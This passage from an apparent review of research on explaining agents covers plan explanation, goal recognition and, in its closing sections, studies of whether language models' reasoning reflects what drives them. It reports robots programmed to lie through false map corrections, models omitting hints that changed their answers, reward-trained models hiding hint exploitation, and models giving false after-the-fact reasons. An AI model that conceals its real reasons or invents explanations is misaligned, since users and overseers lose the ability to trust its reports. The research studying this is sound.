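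The study also measured how much plan cost rises when a robot tries to avoid explaining itself. The robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. Plans that already looked best on the participant's map needed no corrections but had a cost of 16. Participants still asked for an explanation of these plans about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute these requests to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and to the difficulty of finding the best route. That difficulty counts against the assumption that listeners plan as well as the software.

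This is reasonable evidence that people can use such corrections to judge a route, but weaker evidence for the method as a whole, because every difference concerned a map. The researchers had also supplied the participants' maps, so the robot had an exact model of what they believed.

### Finding the difference through dialogue

Robots outside the laboratory rarely have an accurate model of what the listener believes. The 2017 paper acknowledged that a robot would have to learn this model, but assumed for simplicity that the robot already had it. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls that assumption unrealistic for robots that assist people, because people would find it a burden to describe everything they believe. Its system uses a language model to predict how the person's model differs from the robot's, based on the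 person's question and the robot's data. Other researchers compute explanations that work for several possible listener models. Both approaches still rely on guesses about the listener, and a wrong guess could lead the robot to correct a mistake the person never made.

In *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue*, Dennis and Oren (2021) let a person and an agent work out together where their accounts of the agent's behaviour differ. The agent is a simple BDI agent that keeps its plans in order of priority and selects the first one whose conditions are true. Each speaker has a *trace*, a step-by-step account of what the agent perceived, believed, selected and did. The agent's trace is its own record, and the person's is what they think happened. Neither speaker knows the other's trace at the start.

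The conversation begins when one speaker asks why the agent did or didn't do something, and it works backwards from there:

- If someone asks about an action, the answer is the plan that produced it.
- If someone asks about a plan, the answer is the beliefs that met its conditions.
- If someone asks about a belief, the answer is either an observation or an earlier plan that changed the belief.

At each step, the other speaker can accept the answer, ask why, or in some cases assert something different. The questioning ends at an observation, a plan that one speaker didn't know about, or a disagreement over which plan has priority.

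In one example, a rover reaches a waypoint but doesn't continue to the sampling site. The person asks why, and the rover asks why they expected it to move. The person describes the plan they had in mind, which requires the rover to be at the waypoint, have the goal of reaching the sample, and believe the terrain is safe. The rover agrees about the waypoint and the goal, but replies that at step 15 it stopped believing the terrain was safe. When the person asks why, it answers that its belief changed because of what it perceived. In another example, a robot inspects barrels when the person expected it to inspect a wall. Both speakers know both plans, and they find that they differ because the person thought the wall had priority.

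Dennis and Oren prove that every such dialogue ends, because the questions move back through a finite record. They also show that if the speakers disagree about what the agent did, some dialogue will reach the source of the disagreement. A speaker can find it by never accepting a claim they disagree with and always asking why. This works even if the agent has no model of the person beforehand and the person doesn't know what they got wrong.

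Explaining through dialogue takes longer. The rover example takes twelve utterances, whereas an agent using model reconciliation with a correct model of the person could simply report that the terrain was unsafe. Both speakers in the examples were programs, although the software labelled one "human". The proofs assume that both speakers apply the agent's rules without error, and Dennis and Oren say that the method needs to allow for people who forget a belief or a rule. Each dialogue is guaranteed to find only one disagreement, and the paper doesn't cover how people revise their beliefs afterwards.

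Finding a difference doesn't show who is right. A faulty sensor may have led the rover to perceive the terrain as unsafe, in which case its stated reason is faithful but its belief is false. The dialogue at least shows the person what to check. The 2017 paper on model reconciliation also allows for the robot being wrong, since the listener may dispute a correction and try to change the robot's model.

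### Deciding when to explain

Dennis and Oren's agent explains itself only when asked, but a household robot might do better to explain a strange action before anyone asks, provided it doesn't explain everything. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, surveyed 33 people from academic institutions about when they would want such explanations. Participants read about a kitchen robot that does something unexpected. For example, someone asks it to load the used cups into the dishwasher, and it goes to the dishwasher first although the cups are nearer. Participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation.

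Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.30, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.93 to 5.62. This is what one would expect if explanations are needed when the person's picture differs from the robot's. The estimate comes from 120 responses, but each person gave several, so it is less certain than 120 separate people would make it. Participants also rated how useful six kinds of explanation were:

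| Content of the explanation | Mean rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Key facts behind the action | 4.38 |
| Key facts plus an unnecessary later action | 4.06 |
| Extensive list of current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Extensive list of current intentions | 3.34 |
| High-level goal | 1.59 |
| The action alone | 1.53 |

In the dishwasher case, the key facts are that the door is closed and that the robot can't open it while holding cups. The goal's low rating makes sense, because the person who gave the order already knows the goal. Broekens and colleagues recommended the parent goal as the default explanation, but it may be of little use to someone who set that goal.

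Wang and colleagues then wrote two algorithms. The first detects surprising actions by storing, for each action, the set of actions the person expects to follow it. If the robot's next action is not in the set, the robot explains it and adds it to the set. A robot that starts with empty sets explains every new pair of actions once, but developers can add common pairs beforehand, such as opening a door and going through it. The robot can keep separate sets for different people, so that someone who didn't hear the order gets an explanation that the person who gave it doesn't need.

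The second algorithm chooses the content. It collects the conditions that led the robot to adopt its current intention and the larger intentions it serves. It then looks ahead in the plan for the first action that will change one of these conditions. In the dishwasher example, it finds that the door is closed and that the robot plans to open it.

The researchers implemented both algorithms for a simulated robot but didn't test them on users. A list of expected pairs is a crude model of surprise. Once the robot has explained why it went to the dishwasher first, it will treat that choice as expected from then on, even when the door is already open and going there first makes no sense. The robot also assumes that the person heard and remembered the explanation.

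### Explaining advice by the listener's own reasons

The agents discussed so far explain their own actions, but when an agent advises someone else to act, the relevant beliefs and goals may be the listener's. Abdulrahman, Richards and Bilgin (2021), in *Reason Explanation for Encouraging Behaviour Change Intention*, built a virtual advisor called Sarah on this principle. Sarah recommended joining a study group, exercising and meeting new people to reduce study stress. For each activity, it asked students multiple-choice questions about their beliefs or goals, then tailored its advice and explained it with phrases such as "you think" or "you want to".

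The researchers divided 91 university students into three groups. When Sarah explained its advice, it referred to the students' beliefs in one group (33 students), their goals in another (34) and both in the third (24). Students rated on a five-point scale how often they intended to do each activity, before and immediately after the conversation. About half of them answered again three weeks later.

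Intentions rose in all three groups. The average intention to join a study group rose from 2.18 to 2.70 among students who heard reasons based on beliefs, from 2.24 to 2.62 among those who heard reasons based on goals, and from 2.29 to 2.46 among those who heard both. The last increase was not statistically significant, but all the increases for exercise and meeting people were. Overall, the three groups didn't differ in how much their intentions changed. Among students aged 20 or younger, those who heard both kinds of reason became less willing to join a study group than the others did. The researchers suggest that the longer explanation demanded too much effort. After three weeks, intentions had not changed significantly from their level just after the conversation, but with only 46 replies, the study could easily have missed a moderate decline.

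No group received the advice without an explanation, so the increases could have come from the advice itself, from talking to a friendly character, or from answering the same questions twice. Students' trust in Sarah helped predict whether they became more willing to exercise and meet people, but the kind of explanation made no difference to that trust.

Sarah also illustrates the main objection to fitting explanations to the listener, that such explanations may persuade people without informing them. The stated aim of the research was to find explanations that could persuade users to adopt healthier behaviour, and the researchers measured success by the students' intentions. They didn't test whether students understood why the activities might reduce stress. The students' beliefs also don't fully explain the advice. Those beliefs affected how Sarah tailored each recommendation, but the researchers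 had chosen the three activities beforehand, and every student received the same ones. The advice may well have been good for the students, since specialists at the university had designed it, but Sarah's method would work the same way with bad advice.

### When a correction is false

A robot could use model reconciliation to deceive its listener. Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the method's developers, told ASU News in *When is it OK for AI to lie?* (2019) that once he has a mental model of someone, "I can manipulate it and tell you lies". Chakraborti and Kambhampati's *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?* shows how. The original method searches only for corrections that move the listener's model towards the robot's own. If a programmer removes that restriction, the same search can return whatever changes make the plan look best, including false ones.

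The paper's example is set in a building much like the commander's. The robot needs two true corrections to justify its detour, but one false correction would be enough. It could deny that a door exists, which the paper calls a *lie of omission* because the robot denies part of its own model, or it could invent rubble in front of the door, which is a *lie of commission*. Either lie is shorter than the truth and leaves the commander unable to think of a better route. The robot could even justify a bad plan this way, since changing the listener's model can make almost any plan look best.

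Designers can answer the charge that model reconciliation is inherently deceptive well by keeping the 2017 method's restriction, which requires every correction to agree with the robot's model. This rules out statements that the model contradicts, but not false statements that result from honest mistakes in the model. Chakraborti and Kambhampati stress that the lies they describe don't arise by accident, because somebody has to program them. Lies of commission take more computation than true corrections, because there are many more possible models to search, but lies of omission are easy to compute.

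A robot can mislead someone with true statements. The shortest explanation leaves some of the listener's mistakes uncorrected by design, and Chakraborti and Kambhampati concede that this can affect the person's later decisions. They also ask whether a robot may choose, from equally short explanations, the one the listener prefers to hear over a more valid one. A robot can also deceive without correcting anything, by taking the route the commander expects but for a different reason. In their example, it climbs over the rubble to the swimming pool, apparently to take the photograph the commander wanted, but really to relax by the water.

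People don't agree about whether such lies are acceptable. In *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019) gave 147 people recruited online hypothetical rescue scenarios. One group imagined misleading a human teammate, another judged a robot that misled a human, and the third imagined misleading a robot. Across all the scenarios, which included other kinds of manipulation, participants were split between clear approval and clear disapproval. About 60% of those who imagined misleading a robot approved of a false explanation that satisfied it more efficiently. When the teammate was going to find out, approval remained only in this group.

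Participants were more tolerant of an explanation that was true but unfaithful. In this scenario, the explainer correctly says that two parts of the building aren't connected in the upper half of the map, but this fact played no part in choosing the route. Only 15% of those who imagined a human teammate objected, and support was even higher when a robot gave the explanation. A stated reason may satisfy many listeners if it is true and makes sense of the plan, whereas Langley would also require it to be the reason the agent used.

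Dennis and Oren's dialogue protects the listener better. Its rules allow a speaker to assert only what is in their own trace, so an agent that follows them can't claim there was rubble if its trace contains none. The person can also keep asking why, so the software alone doesn't determine which of the true reasons they hear.

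## Reading an agent's purposes from its behaviour

A dialogue like Dennis and Oren's needs an agent that keeps records and can report them, and many agents do neither. Some researchers therefore try to work out an agent's purposes only by watching it. *Why Interpreting Intent Is Key for Trustworthiness* (2024) argues for doing this with opaque agents, whose decision procedures are private or too complex to follow. According to the paper, AI systems don't really have beliefs, desires or intentions, but describing them as if they did helps people understand and predict them. The paper also concedes that nobody knows yet whether observation alone is enough to recognise an opaque agent's intentions.

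### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett introduced the idea of the *intentional stance*, which means treating a system as having the beliefs and goals that best predict what it does. If a woman walks to the fridge, an observer might suppose that she wants a beer and believes there is one inside. The observer can then predict that she will look elsewhere if the fridge is empty. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, point out that goals are useful in explanations because they stay the same when circumstances change. Someone who intends to drive home will take another road if the usual one is closed.

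On this view, an attributed purpose is correct if it predicts the agent's behaviour well, even if nothing in the agent's memory matches it. This standard is weaker than Langley's, which requires the agent's actual reason, but it is the only one that someone outside the agent can apply.

Gyevnar and colleagues tested whether people explain self-driving cars in the way de Graaf and Malle had reported for robots. In the first of two studies, 54 people in the United States watched short animations of traffic seen from above. Each person explained what a blue car did in seven of 14 scenarios. Half were told that it was a self-driving car and half only that it was a car. For each scenario, they described the car's actions, explained why it took those actions to reach its goal, explained what had influenced it, and suggested a change that would make it act differently. In the second study, another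 382 people rated 986 of these answers, excluding the descriptions of the car's actions.

Although nobody had asked for purposes, 138 of the 361 plain descriptions (38%) contained wording that the researchers counted as purposive. This count is generous, since it includes phrases such as "have to", and "wait to" was by far the most common. Labelling the car as self-driving made no detectable difference to how much the raters thought an answer mentioned the car's goals, or to how good they thought the answer was. Answers that seemed to mention goals, desires or intentions more got higher ratings for both quality and trust, and the degree to which they seemed to do so predicted the ratings better than any other feature the researchers measured.

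The researchers partly prompted this talk of goals by telling the writers where the car was going. They also varied the label only for the writers. The raters' questions always referred to a self-driving car, so the study can't show whether people would rate the same explanation differently if a human were driving. Gyevnar and colleagues add that people may talk this way for convenience, as when someone says that a car "doesn't want to start today". The study is good evidence that people readily describe a machine's behaviour in terms of purposes, but it doesn't test whether they identify the right ones.

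### Moving so that the goal is obvious

Designers can make an agent's purpose easier to identify by changing how the agent moves. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that are easy to confuse. Motion is *predictable* if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. It is *legible* if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the first part of the motion.

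Suppose a robot's hand is equally far from two cups that stand side by side, and the robot is going to pick up the one on the left. The predictable motion is a straight line, but halfway along it the hand is still in a good position to reach the cup on the right. If the hand swings out to the left first, the path is longer but an observer can tell sooner which cup the robot will pick up.

Dragan and colleagues modelled the observer as someone who expects efficient motion. For each cup, the observer adds the distance the hand has already covered to the shortest remaining distance, and subtracts the length of the best route from the start. The result is the extra distance the hand will have travelled if that cup is the goal. The probability of each cup is proportional to e^(−extra distance), assuming that both were equally likely at first. With illustrative numbers, the observer's beliefs at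 the halfway point would be:

| Path of the hand | Extra distance if the goal is the left cup | Extra distance if the goal is the right cup | Probability of the left cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Curve to the left | 0.6 | 1.9 | 79% |

Their experiments with people supported the prediction that the two properties can conflict, so a robot may have to move in a less expected way to show its goal early. Explicable planning instead aims for plans that match the listener's expectations.

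Designers can also change the environment so that an observer can tell an agent's goals apart early on, as in work by Keren, Gal and Karpas cited in *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (Alshehri, Abdulrahman and colleagues, 2024). In the example, someone could move the cups further apart. Both methods require control over the agent or its environment, which an outside observer usually doesn't have. They also leave the designer free to mislead. The robot that climbed over rubble, for instance, moved as if to take a photograph when its real goal was to relax by the pool.

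### Explaining a guess about the goal

Without that control, an observer can still use the same kind of inference. *Goal recognition* is the task of working out, from the actions seen so far, which of several possible goals an agent is pursuing. For each goal, the program that Alshehri and colleagues used finds the best plan from the agent's starting position. It then finds the best way to reach the goal from the agent's current position, and checks how closely the whole route would match the best plan. A closer match makes the goal more probable.

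Alshehri and colleagues added software that explains these conclusions to people. To decide what the explanations should contain, they first asked 36 people to watch a player in Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes to marked places, and say which places the player was aiming for and why. They also analysed 132 predictions by expert commentators on the strategy game StarCraft. People often justified a prediction with one telling observation, for example that the player had moved above a box and so was probably going to push it down.

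The software looks for such an observation with a measure called *weight of evidence*. If all goals were equally likely at first, the weight of evidence for goal g over goal h is log(P(g)/P(h)), where each probability takes account of the actions so far. In the paper's example, an agent moves through a grid with three possible goals. Over three successive moves, the probabilities of goals 2 and 1 change as follows:

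| Probability of goal 2 | Probability of goal 1 | Weight of evidence for 2 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.69 |

The next move raises the weight to 0.85. If someone asks why the program predicts goal 2, it cites the move with the highest weight, the agent's move up from cell 26 to cell 17. If someone asks why it doesn't predict goal 1, the program cites the move with the lowest weight and adds what the agent would have done if it had been pursuing goal 1. Here the agent moved right from cell 23 instead of up.

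These answers explain why an observer should believe the agent has a certain goal, not why the agent acted. For example, the move up from cell 26 is evidence that the agent has goal 2, but it wasn't the agent's reason for acting.

The scoring also seems to favour recent moves. Each weight reflects everything seen so far, so when an agent heads steadily for one goal, the last move gets the highest score even if an earlier one revealed the goal. In the researchers' first test, three graduate students picked the most important moves in 15 Sokoban scenarios. The software's choices fully matched theirs on "why" questions in 11 scenarios and on "why not" questions in 14. In one scenario where they differed, the students included the second move among their reasons for the predicted goal, while the software ranked it last among the moves with any weight. The scoring's tilt towards recent moves may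 explain this difference, but Alshehri and colleagues suggest that the students had confused the two questions. When the students later compared the explanations for the disputed scenarios, all three preferred the software's.

In the second test, 65 participants watched six unfinished Sokoban games, saw the program's conclusions and predicted the player's goal. The 32 who also received explanations predicted significantly better (p = 0.03). They also rated the program as more reliable and safer, but their confidence in it and their ratings of its predictability did not differ significantly from the other group's at the 5% level. The comparison group received no explanation, so the test can't show that weight of evidence works better than another way of choosing what to cite.

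The third test was closer to real use. In it, 280 participants judged where a ship was heading, whether it was doing anything illegal, and whether the coast guard should intercept it. One group worked without help, a second saw the program's conclusions, a third also saw the main evidence for them, and a fourth saw both the evidence and what the ship would have done if it had another goal. Alshehri and colleagues report that their explanations led to better decisions than the baselines did.

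### Policy graphs

Goal recognition of this kind needs a model of the agent's options and assumes that the agent is reasonably efficient. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) starts instead from a record of what an agent has done. An analyst first sorts the recorded situations into a manageable number of states, described in words the listener understands. A *policy graph* has one node for each state, and its edges show how often the agent took a particular action in one state and ended up in another.

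The analyst then proposes desires to test. In this method, a desire consists of an action and the states in which the agent would want to perform it, such as serving soup when standing at the counter with a full dish. The agent's *intention* toward a desire in a given state is the probability that it will fulfil the desire from there. To calculate this, the software multiplies the probability of each path to a state where the action is possible by the probability that the agent then performs the action, and adds up the results.

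Suppose an office robot can be in the hall, in the kitchen, or on its charging dock, where its run ends. The analyst wants to know whether it intends to make coffee. From the hall, the robot ends up in the kitchen 60% of the time and on the dock 40% of the time. In the kitchen, it makes coffee 80% of the time and otherwise goes back to the hall. Its intentions are:

- I(dock) = 0
- I(kitchen) = 0.8 + 0.2 × I(hall)
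- I(hall) = 0.6 × I(kitchen) + 0.4 × I(dock)

Solving these gives 0.91 in the kitchen and 0.55 in the hall. The analyst also chooses a *commitment threshold*, the lowest value that counts as having the intention. With a threshold of 0.5, the robot intends to make coffee in both rooms, but with 0.6 it has that intention only in the kitchen. A lower threshold lets the analyst explain more of what the agent does, but more of the intentions the analyst attributes to it will go unfulfilled.

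The software answers "why" questions by checking whether an action raised the value of an intention. Going from the hall to the kitchen raises the value of the intention to make coffee from 0.55 to 0.91, so the software answers that the robot went there to make coffee. For gambles that usually fail, such as buying a lottery ticket to get rich, the software can report how likely the action was to help and how much it would help.

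Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tried the method on Overcooked, a game in which two agents prepare and deliver onion soup together. They watched 1,500 games for each graph and tested desires such as serving soup and adding onions to a pot. In one kitchen, with a threshold of 0.5, the method attributed at least one intention to an agent trained by reinforcement learning 77% of the time, and an attributed intention had a 91% chance of being fulfilled. In another kitchen, it attributed an intention to the agents that specialised in delivering soup only about 15% of the time, and these agents appeared idle for most of the remaining time.

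The answers also need rewriting before most people could use them. For example, the software's explanation for why an agent acted was that the agent wanted "to do Interact for the purpose of furthering desire_to_service", with a 0.99 probability of an expected increase of 0.01.

### Wanted goals and easy goals

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues included an agent that chose its actions at random. Its attributed intentions were also very reliable, because the threshold limited them to the rare states from which even random actions would probably fulfil a desire. In one kitchen, the agent spent less than 0.1% of its time in these states, so the overall figures distinguished it from an agent pursuing a goal. But within such a state, the graph gives a random agent the same high intention as one pursuing the goal.

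Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, traces this problem to the definition. The probability of fulfilling a desire depends on both what the agent chooses and how the world responds, and a single number can't separate the two. She proposes comparing this probability with the *potential intention*, the highest probability the agent could reach if it chose every action to fulfil that desire. Three versions of the office robot illustrate the comparison. The first two make coffee 80% of the time when in the kitchen, as before, and the third acts at random.

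| Situation in the hall | Intention | Potential intention |
|---|---|---|
| Always heads for the kitchen, but people send it to the dock 40% of the time | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Could always reach the kitchen, but chooses the dock 40% of the time | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Acts at random, but the hall leads only to the kitchen and back | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The original measure treats the first two robots alike. Potential intention separates them, since the first does almost as much as it can to make coffee and the second doesn't. The third robot has the highest possible intention because it will press the right button sooner or later, and its potential intention is equally high. By comparing the two values, the analyst can tell that making coffee was easy for this robot, but not whether the robot was trying to make it. To find that out, the analyst would also need to compare it with a robot known to act at random.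 Montese describes potential intention as work in progress and reports no results for it yet.

### What observation leaves open

All these methods can find only the purposes that somebody thought to test. Alshehri and colleagues' program starts with a list of goals, and Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues' analyst has to supply the desires. Sometimes a gap in the list is obvious. In one Overcooked kitchen, two of the agents couldn't reach the pots or the serving counter, so the proposed desires explained nothing they did. The researchers suggest testing other desires, such as putting onions on the shared counter. A gap is much harder to notice when the agent's behaviour fits a purpose on the list. An observer who tested whether Caglar and colleagues' robot wanted a short, safe path would find that it did, and would have no reason to look for the advertiser's goal. Software could search for desires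 automatically, but Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues warn that coincidences in the data might then produce nonsensical explanations.

The result also depends on how the analyst describes the states. To check their descriptions, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues had a copy built from the agent's policy graph play in its place. For one agent, the pair's score fell from about 108 points to zero when the copy used either of the two descriptions that left out its partner's position. Adding the position restored the score. Yet the descriptions hardly differed in how often the method could attribute an intention or how often the agent fulfilled it. High scores on those measures therefore don't show that a graph has captured how the agent decides.

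According to Montese, existing methods either assume that an agent pursues a single goal or report only its most probable goals. A self-driving car may want to change lanes and avoid a collision at the same time, and an explanation that gives only one aim can't show how the car weighed them. In Overcooked, an agent carrying an onion sometimes had a high intention toward both pots until it used one of them. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues concluded that it was choosing between the pots at random.

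Behaviour depends on beliefs as well as goals, which is partly why Johnson doubted that observation was enough. Alshehri and colleagues assume for simplicity that the agent and the observer see the situation the same way. The commander with the outdated map would break this assumption. On that map, a robot heading for the pump room is ignoring two shorter routes to the far room, so the commander might reasonably infer that it wants something in the pump room. In fact, the robot is pursuing the goal the commander gave it, and only its beliefs about the corridors differ from the commander's. An observer could try to infer beliefs and goals together, but then even more combinations would fit the same movements.

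A supporter of observation can reply that even if it can't identify an agent's purposes on its own, it can test what the agent says about itself, without relying on the agent's honesty or the developer's cooperation. Montese and her colleagues have applied policy graphs to recordings of real driving, and the method can pick out conduct such as ignoring stop signs. If a car's software claimed that the car always gives way to pedestrians, an analyst could test that claim directly.

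Such a test is better at refuting a stated reason than at confirming it. Suppose the self-driving car whose camera missed the red lights claims that it ran them because its passenger was dangerously ill. Its behaviour on that journey fits the claim. An observer with records of many journeys would see that the car also runs red lights when empty, and could reject the explanation without knowing about the camera. If the car had stopped at all the other red lights in the records, the claim would be more believable but could still be false, because the camera might have failed only on that journey.

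## Whether language models report the reasons they act on

Suppose the commander's robot ran on a language model. Before each action, the model would write a passage such as "The bridge is down, so I can't reach the depot. I'll watch the near road." It would then issue a command, read the robot's sensor readings, and write the next passage. *From Features to Actions* (2026) describes a method called ReAct that alternates reasoning and action this way. The passages are the agent's *reasoning text*, often called its chain of thought, and developers train *reasoning models* to write a lot of it before they answer. If the commander later asked why the robot had given up on the depot, the model would write a second kind of text, a *self-explanation*.

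A BDI agent's software can look up the belief it acted on, but a language model produces its reasons as it does all its text, by repeatedly predicting the next *token* (a word or part of a word). The model generates reasoning text before it acts and uses it as input when choosing the action, so this text may have influenced the choice. A self-explanation can't have, because the model generates it after acting. Both kinds of text can be fluent and sensible without being faithful.

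Users may not see a model's reasoning text. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) notes that OpenAI's o1 model hides this text and sometimes shows a cleaned-up summary instead. The paper argues that calling such text "thinking" gives people false confidence in it, and that little concrete evidence supports treating it as thinking.

### Planted hints

Sceptics have tested faithfulness by adding something that influences a model's answer and checking whether the model's reasoning text mentions it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added misleading cues to their questions, such as an answer supposedly suggested by an expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the reasoning text didn't mention them.

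Chen, Benton and colleagues developed this into a standard test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young later used the same design:

1. Put a multiple-choice question to the model and record its answer.
2. Put the question again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the reasoning text in those cases acknowledges the hint.

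According to Young, Chen and colleagues found that when a hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning text acknowledged the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1. They also studied models that had learned through training to exploit hints for reward. The reasoning text of those models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

Young's own study covered 12 reasoning models published for anyone to run. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning text acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not consistently do better. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly double the earlier figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgment.

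The standard matters a great deal. Young had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method first searched for telltale words, counted any match as an acknowledgment, and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of other models. The two methods gave these rates for the same answers:

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Word search, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
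| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question contain an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Nearly every changed answer in the professor's row came with a mention of the professor, but the judge found that only about half of the reasoning relied on him. Presumably the text often noted his opinion and then argued for the answer on other grounds. Whether such reasoning is faithful depends on how much his opinion contributed to the answer, which neither method measures.

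Step 3 of the test can also produce errors. Young ran each question only once without hints, so if a model switches to the hinted option by chance, its answer is counted as influenced by the hint. The model's reasoning text then counts as unfaithful if it leaves out the hint, even though the hint had no effect. This probably doesn't explain rates as low as 25%, but it makes small differences between models hard to interpret.

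People who see only the final answer learn much less. By a rough keyword count, the reasoning text mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases, while the final answer mentioned it in about 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and zero. Young takes this to mean that models suppress mention of the hint. A simpler possibility is that a short answer to a multiple-choice question leaves out most of the reasoning, including the hint. Either way, users who can't see the reasoning text usually don't find out what changed the answer.

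Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found it on standard test questions, including in reasoning models, though less often. One sign of it is that a model gives the same answer to two opposite questions, with a different argument each time. If a model answered "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked whether it is shorter, at least one of its arguments would not be the real reason for its answer.

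### Reasons given afterwards

The hint tests mainly examine text that the model writes before it answers. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the explanations models give afterwards. The researchers asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, in which the models almost always included Albert Einstein. They then inserted a reason for excluding him into the reasoning text, as though the model had written it. A hostile version rejected Einstein because he was human and the model hated humans. A mild version rejected him because pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. Afterwards the researchers asked the model why it hadn't mentioned him.

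Across 50 such questions, with 100 runs for each model and version, the results were:

| Model | Still listed the item (hostile) | Still listed the item (mild) | Gave the planted reason (hostile) | Gave the planted reason (mild) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Without a planted sentence, all three models listed the expected item more than 99% of the time, so the sentence changed the answers. But the self-explanations usually gave a different reason for leaving the item out, for example that the list was meant to cover diverse scientific fields. When Hao and colleagues put the sentence in the user's request instead, the model attributed the omission to the user.

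Some of the figures for DeepSeek-R1 may be too low. The researchers asked as many follow-up questions as there were runs with a planted sentence, which suggests that they asked why an item was missing even in runs where the model had listed it. Leaving those runs out could raise the rate for mild reasons from 35% to as much as 63%, but the rate for hostile reasons only from 5% to about 7%.

Hao and colleagues describe the models as concealing the planted reason, partly because patterns inside the networks that they associate with deception and flattery became more active during these explanations. The results could also occur without any intention to conceal. Developers train models not to express hatred of people, so a model may give a more acceptable reason whenever the true one is hostile, which would also explain why the models reported mild reasons more often. Either way, the explanation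 would mislead a listener. The experiment can't show how often models misreport reasoning they wrote themselves, because someone else wrote the decisive sentence.

### When the choice forms

Even reasoning that a model writes before it acts may only justify a choice it has already made. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for signs of this in two small reasoning models that had to decide whether to use a tool, such as a search function. They trained a *probe*, a simple statistical classifier, on the numerical activity inside each model just before it wrote its first word of reasoning. Given one case in which the model went on to use a tool and one in which it didn't, the probe correctly identified which was which more than 90% of the time.

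This alone doesn't show that the reasoning had no effect on the decision. If someone asks for a song and no tool can play music, an observer could also predict the decision, even if the model reached it by working through the options. The researchers therefore altered the model's internal activity to favour or discourage using a tool. At the strongest settings, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test and the direction.

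In one example, the model was asked to play the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Normally, the model wrote in its reasoning that no tool could play music, and it declined. After the alteration, it wrote that the user might want the volume tool, and it set the volume to 100. The researchers' alteration caused this action. The model couldn't be expected to report that cause, but it wrote a reason that would seem to explain the action. However, the alteration remained in place while the model wrote its reasoning, so it may have affected the action partly by changing the reasoning. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the choice was complete before the reasoning began.

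In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked how an agent's choices developed as it reasoned. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, moved around a small grid where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a move immediately. In a typical decision, the preferred move stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In nearly all of the 753 decisions where they could identify an explicit statement of the choice, the preference had settled before the statement, typically 523 tokens earlier, so a reader who relied on the statement would date the decision far too late.

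But the reasoning text could still affect the action, even when the sentence announcing the choice did not. When Okcu and colleagues gave the model reasoning from a different decision, it assigned a probability of 60–67% to the move from that decision and only 13–17% to the move it had originally made. In another test, they added a one-sentence claim that the model's second choice was correct. If the model had given its eventual move a probability below 70%, it always switched to the second choice. If that probability was 95% or more, it switched 62.5% of the time.

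The same study compared the agent's actions with what it reported about its surroundings, such as whether it had the key. In the decisions examined this way, the agent's preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one of the six tracked reports switched between right and wrong in only 14 of these changes. An explanation such as "I turned back because I realised the door was locked" would therefore fit few of these changes. In three other cases, the agent correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction but moved that way anyway. *TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar mismatches between what agents say, believe and do in strategy games.

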